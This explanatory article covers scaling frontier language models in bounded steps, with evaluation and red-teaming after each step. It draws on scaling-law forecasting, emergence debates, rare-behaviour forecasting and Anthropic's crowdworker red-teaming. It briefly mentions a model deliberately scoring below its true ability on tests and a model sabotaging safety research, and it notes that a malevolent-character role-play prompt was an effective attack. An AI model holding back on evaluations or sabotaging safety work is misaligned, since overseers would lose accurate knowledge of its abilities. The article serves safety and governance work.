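# Scaling up frontier AI models in steps, with red-teaming after each step

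## What it means to scale in steps and test at each one

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers have improved these models largely by scaling, which means training bigger neural networks on more data with more computing power. Scaling in steps is a less risky way to do this. The developer increases the scale by a limited amount, tests the new model for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and scales up again only if the results are acceptable. The alternative is to scale up in one large jump and test only before release, when the full-strength model already exists.

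### What grows

Three quantities describe the size of a training run. The parameters, $N$, are the adjustable numbers inside the network, which CeSIA's *Scaling*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, compares to knobs. The training data, $D$, is counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training compute, $C$, is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Because compute is a total, running the same chips for twice as long doubles it.

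A simple approximation ties the three together:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

For each token, the network first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass then calculates how each parameter should change to improve that prediction, which takes about four more. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the factor of 6 covers both passes. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives the formula for the standard case, a single pass through the data. If the developer repeats some data, $D$ must include those tokens each time they are used.

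Take Chinchilla, a language model that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind described in 2022. It had 70 billion parameters, and DeepMind's rule was to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes 1.4 trillion tokens. So

$$C \approx 6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The formula leaves open how to divide extra compute between model size and data. OpenAI's researchers concluded in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times bigger and the dataset only twice as big. DeepMind's later results supported growing both by a factor of about 3.1, which for Chinchilla would mean roughly 220 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens of data. Two developers can therefore both announce a "tenfold step" and train quite different models. A plan for a step should specify $N$ and $D$ as well as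 $C$.

### Pretraining, loss and post-training

Most of a language model's general knowledge comes from pretraining, in which the network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text and its parameters are adjusted slightly after every batch. The pretraining loss measures the model's average error on text it has not seen. It is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-four chance would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing blindly among four options. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so people also call it log-perplexity, and lower values of both are better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats the two measures as equivalent, and treats predicting text as equivalent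 to compressing it.

Losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) used OpenAI's measurements of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on one fixed dataset that OpenAI had kept out of training. Since early 2026, the loss on that dataset has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. Comparing companies is harder. As Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, and that alone lowers its loss per token. A developer that changes how it splits text partway through a series of steps will have the same difficulty comparing its own models.

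Loss is useful for planning because it falls along a fairly smooth curve as scale grows. Researchers call a fitted formula for that curve a scaling law, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L_{\infty}$ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, $A$ is a constant, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. The exponent is usually small. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the first systematic study of these curves for language models, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, put it at 0.095 for data, using a version of the formula without the floor. At that value, ten times the data lowers the loss by about a fifth, and twice the data lowers it by about 6 percent, provided that the model is big enough to make use of the data. Because the exponent differs between training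 set-ups, *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model, which holds over the range where it has been fitted and perhaps some way beyond.

During a run the developer regularly saves copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. Each is a working model that testers can load while training continues or is paused. A developer can therefore take a step either by training a new, larger model, which raises both $N$ and $D$, or by pausing one long run at planned points, which raises only $D$. Pausing takes almost no extra compute. If the developer instead trains a separate intermediate model to split a tenfold increase in compute into two equal steps, that model takes about a third as much compute as the final one. However, a checkpoint from the middle of a run tends to perform a little worse than a model whose training was planned to end there, so it needs its own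 forecast.

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants during reinforcement learning, and that pretraining loss measures none of these abilities.

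A developer who watches only pretraining can miss gains in ability. Ivanov estimated the size of these gains in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), using reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores still rose over time, at 52 percent of the speed of the best open models overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models, but even half of it would justify treating a large round of post-training as a separate step, with testing afterwards. Ability can also grow without any training, because a model often answers better when it spends more computation on each answer. Effective compute, which credits better methods as well as more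 hardware, is an attempt to measure all of these gains on one scale.

### Red-teaming and evaluation

In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and look for any harmful ability or behaviour they can find. An evaluation is a repeatable test with a defined score, such as the share of a fixed set of hacking exercises that a model completes. People often use "red-teaming" for both, and *What is Red Teaming?*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes several quite different exercises under that name.

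Microsoft combined open-ended probing with measurement in its work on GPT-4. After the company learned of the model in October 2022, more than 20 specialists in fields from law to security probed the raw version to find as many risks as they could. Later, as the Bing chat product took shape, more than 50 specialists attacked it in weekly rounds. They started from the earlier list of risks and still found new ones. Microsoft then used their examples as seeds for large-scale measurement, which the weekly rounds could not replace.

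Anthropic tested its models for biological weapons risks in a similar way in 2023. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months probing the models, and Anthropic turned their findings into quantitative evaluations. Programs can do part of the search for harmful behavior. DeepMind had one language model write questions for another, used a scoring model to pick out the offensive replies, and collected about 500,000 questions that drew them.

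A process that runs over many steps needs both fixed evaluations and red-teaming. Scores show a trend only if the test stays the same from one model to the next, but a fixed test covers only the dangers its writers thought of. It makes sense to red-team every new model from scratch and turn each important finding into an evaluation. The developer can then run that evaluation on its saved older models too, and learn whether the ability is new or had been growing unnoticed for several steps. What red-teaming finds will always depend somewhat on who does it, and the Frontier Model Forum describes the practice as "presently more art than science".

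### The basic cycle

Suppose a developer has a model of Chinchilla's size and wants to train one with ten times the compute. It scales up in two equal steps, each multiplying compute by about 3.2.

1. Before training, the developer writes down a forecast for the next model. The scaling law supplies the expected loss, and the trend across smaller models supplies the expected scores on evaluations of dangerous abilities. It also writes down which results would stop the programme.
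2. It trains one step, to about $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and no further.
3. Testers repeat the evaluations from the previous step and red-team the new model. They do this after at least some post-training, since a raw pretrained model shows only part of what it can be made to do.
4. The developer compares the results with the forecast. A loss well off the curve points to a fault or to a change in the training method. A jump in a dangerous ability while the loss stayed on its curve is more worrying, because the loss gave no warning this time and may give none next time.
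5. Someone with the authority to halt the programme decides whether to continue, or to wait until safeguards have caught up. If the answer is to continue, the developer makes a new forecast with one more data point behind it.

The written forecast is the easiest part to skip. Without one, almost any result can look unsurprising in hindsight, and the developer loses its best check on whether it understands what it is building. CeSIA gives a harmless example of a surprising result. Researchers gave the same prompt to versions of Parti, a program that makes images from text, that differed only in number of parameters. The program became able to spell words correctly in its pictures somewhere between 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. It is hard to see how anyone would have known to look for this from a loss curve alone.

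### Limits on training and limits on release

Staged scaling limits which models a developer creates. It is easy to confuse with staged release, also known as staged deployment, in which the developer opens a finished model to a few users first, then to more as confidence grows. Restricting a model to ten trusted customers does not protect against thieves copying its parameters from the developer's servers, or against the risks of the developer's own staff using it on internal systems. A company could also scale slowly and still release every new model to the public on its first day, which would invite misuse.

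Early statements of the idea discussed training and release together, with more emphasis on release. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, mostly argues for deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans, gradually, so that society can adapt and nobody has only "one shot to get it right". A few sentences concern training. OpenAI wrote that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models. It also wanted public standards for when to stop a training run. It did not propose red-teaming after each increase, and the phrase "at some point" committed it to very little. Serious discussion of shared limits resumed in November 2026, when Pachocki proposed a version based on perplexity.

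Soon after OpenAI's statement, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked experts what companies trying to build AGI should do. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The survey contained 50 statements, some of them optional. These are the ones closest to scaling in steps:

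| What AI companies should do | Agreed | Strongly agreed | Disagreed | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | 98.0% | 86.3% | 0% | 51 |
| Commission external red teams before deployment | 98.0% | 82.4% | 2.0% | 51 |
| Assess risks before training powerful models | 94.1% | 78.4% | 5.9% | 51 |
| Pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 92.2% | 74.5% | 3.9% | 51 |
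| Deploy powerful models in stages | 92.2% | 49.0% | 3.9% | 51 |
| Increase the compute of the largest training runs only gradually | 80.4% | 39.2% | 3.9% | 51 |
| Not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones | 56.8% | 21.6% | 16.2% | 37 |

Gradual scaling had the support of 41 of the 51 respondents (80 percent), a little below the 85.2 percent average for the whole list, and much of that support was mild. Company staff and the other respondents rated it about equally. Company staff rated pausing lower than the others did (a mean of 1.4 against 1.9, on a scale from −2 to 2), but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

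The last row, which Schuett and colleagues labelled "avoid capabilities jumps", drew more disagreement than any other statement in the survey. Despite its label, the statement is about deployment, so a company could comply with it while training a vastly more capable model and keeping it in-house. It also compares the new model with any existing model, so a company that trails the leader could make an enormous jump over its own previous models and still comply.

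These figures show little more than that the practices were popular among people who already worked on AI safety and governance. Schuett and colleagues chose the sample by hand, did not ask for reasons, and suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement. Respondents did not have to say how fast "gradually" is. *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (david_reinstein and Pacchiardi, 2025) summarises two later reviews, which rated the work highly but also pointed to sampling bias.

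No statement in the survey combined gradual scaling with testing at each increase. One respondent came closest when asked what the list had left out, and suggested that companies should run evaluations during training and be ready to stop and analyse any run that looks risky.

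## Why test after every increase, and what smaller models can predict

The case for testing after every increase in scale has four premises:

1. Developers can predict a larger model's loss well, but its particular abilities much less well.
2. A model can do harm before its release, because thieves may copy it or because the developer's own staff may put it to work.
3. A small increase limits how much the new model is likely to differ from one that people have already tested.
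4. Changing course costs less early in a programme than late.

If these four premises hold, a developer who makes one large jump and tests at the end will discover a dangerous ability only after building the model and spending most of the money. Researchers have argued about the first premise for years. The other three rest more on reasoning than on experiments.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

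Early large language models seemed to acquire some abilities all at once. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) lists dozens of examples. It calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models' results would not have predicted it. For instance, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on short arithmetic problems stayed close to zero until training compute reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and then rose well above chance.

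Experts can easily misread why a model fails. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its architecture was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general kind of architecture and about eight times the compute.

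In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability $p$, and the test gives credit only when all $L$ digits are right. If the digits are independent, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}.$$

For a five-digit answer, raising the per-digit accuracy $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 increases the accuracy of the whole answer from 3 percent to 17 percent to 59 percent. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score appears to jump. A small test set can exaggerate the jump, because a true accuracy of 3 percent can easily be measured as zero.

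Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with scale. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics.

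Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six of their tasks, loss was improving at scales where the scores were still flat, but they could not use the loss to predict when the scores would rise. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, then found cases where emergence persisted under a different metric. On two large multiple-choice exams, even the probability a model gave to the correct option began to improve only once pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level.

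The metric explanation probably accounts for most of the published examples. It is less reassuring about danger than it sounds, because harm often depends on all-or-nothing success. A hacker needs the whole attack to work. If an attack has 20 steps and no room for error, a model that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time completes the attack 12 percent of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 98 percent of the time completes it 67 percent of the time. Testers who record only completed attacks would see a jump, but scoring the individual steps as well would give them some warning.

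Schaeffer and others returned to the subject in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which contrasts "strongly-predictable" pretraining loss with specific abilities, which have been hard to predict. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how unpredictable jumps in ability are, and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. In one of the report's examples, models became sharply better at adding large numbers because people prompted them to work step by step, not because of scale.

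### Forecasting from a ladder of smaller models

To forecast a large model's score, a developer trains a ladder of small ones, using the same recipe at increasing amounts of compute. It gives each the same test, fits a curve to the scores and extends the curve to the planned size. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used a particularly simple curve:

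$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$Q$ is the share of questions the model gets right, $C$ is training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted separately for each test. On multiple-choice tests, the score first needs a correction for lucky guesses. A model that answers 40 percent of four-option questions correctly, where guessing would give 25 percent, has a corrected score of (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20 percent.

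Suppose one model on the ladder has a corrected score of 20 percent and another, with ten times the compute, has 30 percent. Then $-\ln Q$ has dropped from 1.61 to 1.20, about a quarter. Another tenfold increase should lower it by a quarter again, to 0.90, which corresponds to a score of 41 percent. Such a curve always fits two points perfectly, so a real ladder needs several more models. The developer can check the method by hiding the largest model's result and predicting it from the others.

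The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI forecast parts of GPT-4's performance from smaller models. The company fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI used the law to predict the model's final loss on internal code kept out of the training data, and the prediction was very accurate.

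OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It registered these predictions before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI's report charts only the third-easiest group, for which the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says its predictions for the other five were almost as accurate, with the main exception being the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

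OpenAI's method averages the logarithm of each problem's pass rate, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the fit included only problems that every small model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This omission matters for forecasting danger, because if small models never succeed at a dangerous task, the method has nothing to extrapolate from. Giving small models more attempts can help. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds, and finds that the choice of $k$ affects how predictable the results are.

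Krajewski and colleagues at Apple tested such forecasts. They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, then predicted scores on 12 common benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any used to fit the curve. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on grade-school mathematics. They too had trouble near the bottom of the scale, and fitted the curve only to results at least 5 points above chance.

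Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, were much more pessimistic. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a smooth, predictable line against loss on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate. Small changes in set-up could also change the pattern. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one group's experiments but improved steadily in another's, which used different models and a different number of answer choices.

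The two results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues controlled the training recipe, kept the ratio of data to parameters fixed and predicted task scores directly from compute. Lourie and colleagues used other people's models and looked for a straight-line relation between task scores and loss, which is a weaker guide. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. A developer that trains its own series of increasingly large models is closer to Krajewski and colleagues' set-up, but only while it keeps the recipe fixed, and frontier developers change theirs constantly.

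Developers can avoid choosing a formula by learning from many past curves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the histories of openly available models. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percent, against 3.56 percent for a conventional S-shaped curve. These figures are encouraging for familiar benchmarks, but it would be rash to expect the same accuracy on tests of dangerous abilities, where there are fewer past results and small models often score zero. Ladders also usually cover only pretraining, so a developer that uses a lot of reinforcement learning needs to apply it to the small models too.

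Measurements inside the network may eventually give earlier warnings than scores. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny language models that differed only in their random seeds. Each one abruptly learned to continue a repeated sequence between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. A component that looks back at the previous token formed a median of 975 steps earlier. The training loss was equally good at predicting which models would learn first, but it gave only 50 steps of warning.

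Howe then applied the forecasting rule, without changing it further, to 20 new models, ten with a different design and ten trained on a different artificial language. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of them. In a language where looking back one token was useful on its own, the rule raised a false alarm for all ten models that Howe had prevented from gaining the ability. Adding a second signal, based on the models' behaviour, removed the false alarms. To use such a method on a frontier model, a developer would need to know which internal component develops before an ability such as hacking, and for most abilities this is unknown.

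### Forecasting rare behaviours

Some failures are too rare to show up in an ordinary test. If one prompt in 100,000 gets a model to give dangerous instructions, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 1 percent chance of including such a prompt, but a million prompts from users will almost certainly include at least one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, estimated these risks from tests in which nothing had gone wrong. The method has four steps:

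1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability $p$ that the model shows the bad behaviour. The tester can sample many answers to the same prompt, or read the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it. The statistics of extreme values suggest that these points should lie near a straight line.
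4. Extend the line to the rarity of interest, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models, using prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. The researchers paid particular attention to underestimates because these give developers "a false sense of security".

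The method relies on the assumption that test prompts resemble those in real use, and attackers will try to break that assumption. It extrapolates from few prompts to many for a single model. It does not predict how the next, larger model will behave, so a developer has to repeat it after every step.

### Red-teaming models of different sizes

If models became steadily easier or harder to attack as they grew, a developer could extrapolate that too. Anthropic tested this in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). It hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make an AI assistant say harmful things. The assistant ran on one of 12 models, picked at random without the workers knowing which. There were four types of model, each with 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters. At each turn the workers saw two replies and chose the more harmful, and at the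 end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. A separate model, trained on the workers' choices, scored how harmless each reply was.

| Type of model | How it differed | Attacks | Harmlessness score as size grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | One example conversation in the prompt | 5,152 | Flat |
| Prompted | 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation | 21,957 | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | Wrote 16 replies and showed the 2 that scored as least harmful | 3,981 | Flat, and the hardest type to attack overall |
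| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Trained to earn high scores from the scoring model | 7,871 | Rose: larger models were harder to attack |

Only the RLHF models became harder to attack with scale, and by 52 billion parameters they did as well as rejection sampling. That finding needs some caution because training had optimised the RLHF models for the same score that Ganguli and colleagues used to judge them. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. Those ratings were also noisy. When reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the attacks, their agreement was only poor to fair.

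A developer scaling in steps can't assume that results from one type of training will carry over to another. Wei and colleagues similarly report that fine-tuning on instructions hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. A safeguard that works at one step therefore needs to be tested again at the next, on a model with the same post-training as the version users will get.

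The study also found that fixed tests and live attackers gave different results. Anthropic's earlier work with fixed prompts had suggested that the 14 examples made a model much less toxic, but the crowdworkers found models given the examples no harder to attack than plain ones.

### Harm before release, and the value of small steps

The second premise is that harm can come before release. Once training has produced the parameters, anyone who copies the file has the model, and nobody can recall it. For this reason, *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government licensing of frontier AI, recommends regulation from early development onward. It also lists unapproved deployment, including use inside the company, as a major difficulty for any licensing scheme.

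METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers that are still behind the leaders, includes two rules for which a test shortly before release would come too late. The developer must have protection against theft in place before it creates a model that crosses a capability threshold. Before using a model that can automate AI research, even internally, it must also argue in writing that the model will not, for example, sabotage safety research.

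The third premise, about small steps, is true only as a tendency, because an ability can cross a threshold within any increase, however small. But wide gaps between models create additional surprises. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, so almost any skill that improved between those two sizes would seem to appear suddenly. Smaller steps also shorten the range each forecast must cover, and they leave the developer with a recent, well-tested model for comparison when something unexpected turns up.

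The tenfold increase in two equal steps from the basic cycle illustrates the fourth premise. If the developer trains two separate models, the first uses about 24 percent of the combined compute, so stopping after it saves the other 76 percent. The developer also avoids having to guard a more dangerous model, and its staff and products do not yet depend on one. But if every test finds no problems, the developer has spent extra compute on the intermediate model and extra time waiting. Stepwise testing is therefore more valuable when a developer has less trust in its forecasts.

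### Two objections

If progress is smooth, forecasts might make most of this testing unnecessary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale and found that the best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It projected this trend to October 2028 but warned that slower growth in compute could change it.

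Trends can also speed up. Cotra and Denain found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in early 2026, so a forecast based on the earlier trend would have underestimated the newer models. One dangerous skill can also jump while the average across skills rises steadily, and a forecast covers only the skills that somebody thought to include. The objection does justify some reduction in testing. Under METR's template, a developer can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing its general abilities with those of a model that has already had the full tests.

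The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that frequent testing may only give false comfort if the tests are weak. A blind spot at the first step will probably still be there at the tenth, so ten passes on the same poor test are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks on models trained on some computer code, and saw none that asked for malicious programs. Anthropic's own staff found that asking the RLHF model to play a malevolent character worked well as an attack, but the published attacks didn't include that method either.

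Weak tests are not a reason to make one large jump, because a single test before release would have the same blind spots and fewer chances to discover them. But weak tests can lead a cautious developer to go ahead after a clean result when it might have waited without any results. The best protection is to limit what the developer may do after a pass. METR's template requires the developer to write a safety case before each scale-up, using test results, scaling laws and transcripts to justify how much further it can safely go, and an outside party must approve it. A pass then allows one bounded step and does not certify that the model is safe in general.

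### Writing the prediction down first

A forecast is a useful check only if nobody can adjust it after seeing the result. The following procedure borrows from OpenAI's registered predictions and from Howe, who published each rule before collecting the data used to test it.

1. Fix the test before training starts: the questions, the number of attempts, the prompts and tools, and the post-training the model will have had.
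2. Predict the previous model from the ones below it, using the same method. The errors show how wide the new forecast's range should be.
3. For each evaluation, write down a central estimate and a range that should contain the result 90 percent of the time. If every smaller model scored zero, write "no forecast". That entry means the ability could appear without warning, so it calls for a smaller step or more attempts per problem.
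4. Define a large miss. With 20 evaluations and 90 percent ranges, about two results should fall outside by chance alone. A sensible rule might count any dangerous ability above its range, and any other result that misses by more than twice the width of its range.
5. Give a dated copy to someone outside the training team, and score the model against it once.
6. After a large miss, stop scaling. Repeat the test to rule out a fault or leaked answers, then run it on saved checkpoints to find out when the change began. Have red-teamers look for related abilities that no evaluation covers.
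7. Resume only when someone can explain the miss and a revised method accounts for both the old results and the new one.

A score far below the forecast deserves the same investigation as one far above it. The cause may be harmless, but the testers may have failed to bring out what the model can do, or the model may have held back. In either of those last two cases, the model's real abilities are higher than its score, and the next forecast would be based on a score that is too low.

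## How large each step should be

The developer has to choose in advance which quantity to watch and how far it can rise before the step ends and testing begins again. The main candidates are raw training compute, effective compute, scores on capability tests, and the time since the last full round of tests. The table shows which of these would trigger new tests after each of five kinds of change, if the developer estimates effective compute from pretraining loss.

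| Change | Raw compute | Effective compute | General test scores | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much larger pretraining run | Yes | Yes | Yes | At the next date |
| A better pretraining method | No | Yes | Usually | At the next date |
| A round of reinforcement learning | Only if it uses a lot of compute | No | Usually | At the next date |
| More computation spent on each answer | No | No | Only if the testers allow it too | At the next date |
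| A little training on specialised, dangerous data | No | No | Often not | At the next date |

### Raw compute and effective compute

Raw compute is the simplest trigger, because the developer knows the number before the run starts. But OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, attributes this to a focus on scaling up post-training. A rule that required tests only when a model's final training run used more compute than its predecessor's would not have covered GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 in total, including experiments.

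Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. If a new training recipe matches the old one with a third of the compute, and the developer also doubles the compute, effective compute grows sixfold. To measure the efficiency gain, the developer can train a series of small models of increasing size with each recipe and compare how much compute each recipe needs to reach the same performance.

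The gain can change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older type. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A developer that had measured this gain only on its smallest models would have underestimated it and tested too late. Most of the newer improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tried helped about equally at every size, but their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so it is hard to know how large the gains are at the frontier.

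A developer also cannot multiply the gains from separate improvements. In the same experiments, improvements whose individual gains multiplied to 21.7x gave only a 7.9x gain together. This mistake is less dangerous, because a developer who overestimates effective compute will run tests early.

Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the reference recipe. The gap between transformers and LSTMs widens with scale, so a developer that only makes its transformers bigger will seem to have better algorithms if it compares them with an LSTM. That apparent progress may vanish if the reference is an older transformer. It makes sense to use the same reference recipe for the whole series of steps.

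Estimates of how fast these efficiency gains accumulate across the industry vary enormously:

- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts them at about 4 or 5 times a year, with intervals reaching up to 10.
- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of roughly 3 to 4 times a year.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from an AI safety research institute, gives the figure in its title.
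- The best guess in Epoch AI's explainer is 10 times a year, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

If raw compute stayed constant, a fourfold step in effective compute would take two years at the low end of Epoch AI's interval for the rate of algorithmic progress and about four months at the high end. A developer can get a better estimate from its own scaling ladders and should not use an industry average.

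Measuring effective compute through loss also demands precision. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla team published this formula for loss:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters ($N$) and 1.4 trillion tokens ($D$), the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Doubling both, which is a fourfold step in compute, gives 1.89. These figures are only illustrative, because the constants are specific to DeepMind's data and methods at the time, but they show how little the loss falls in a step that most people would consider large. On this curve, an error of 0.01 in the measured loss would change the estimated compute by about a third.

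### Test scores, elapsed time and specialised data

Scores on capability tests are closer to what the developer cares about. Under METR's template for developers behind the frontier, a model that reaches the limit on any one of several cheap benchmarks must go through much more thorough evaluation. METR leaves the limits blank, but says to set those for dangerous skills well below the scores of human experts and reference models. On BioLP-Bench, a test about biology laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4 percent and OpenAI's o1 scored 33 percent, so a limit of 30 percent would be too high.

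Developers need a model to test before they can get a score, so a score can't limit a training run unless they test checkpoints along the way. Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach full marks. In METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

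Even with a lot of data, it may be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A time limit is crude, but it catches gradual improvements that nobody recorded. METR's template requires developers to run the full evaluations on any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. The six-month limit is meant to catch improvements in post-training. Some companies have adopted similar intervals.

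None of these triggers deals well with specialised data. Google's Minerva is a harmless example. Google fine-tuned its PaLM models on 118 gigabytes of scientific text that preserved the mathematical notation. This took about a tenth of the compute used for pretraining, yet the 8-billion-parameter version outperformed the original 540-billion-parameter PaLM on the hardest mathematics tests. Training on data about pathogens might produce a similar improvement in a more dangerous skill, and a 10 percent increase in compute would be far too small to trigger red-teaming, even if each step were only a doubling of compute.

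METR's template therefore requires the more thorough measures for any model specially trained on chemical or biological data, regardless of its scores. Access to powerful new tools can also change a model's abilities quickly, so a model given such access should get the same treatment.

### How much post-training can add

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) is the best-known attempt to measure these gains. It reviews published results for various improvements made after pretraining and estimates how many times more training compute the original model would have needed to do equally well. This multiple is the compute-equivalent gain. It was more than 5 for most of the improvements and more than 20 for some. The fine-tuning involved usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

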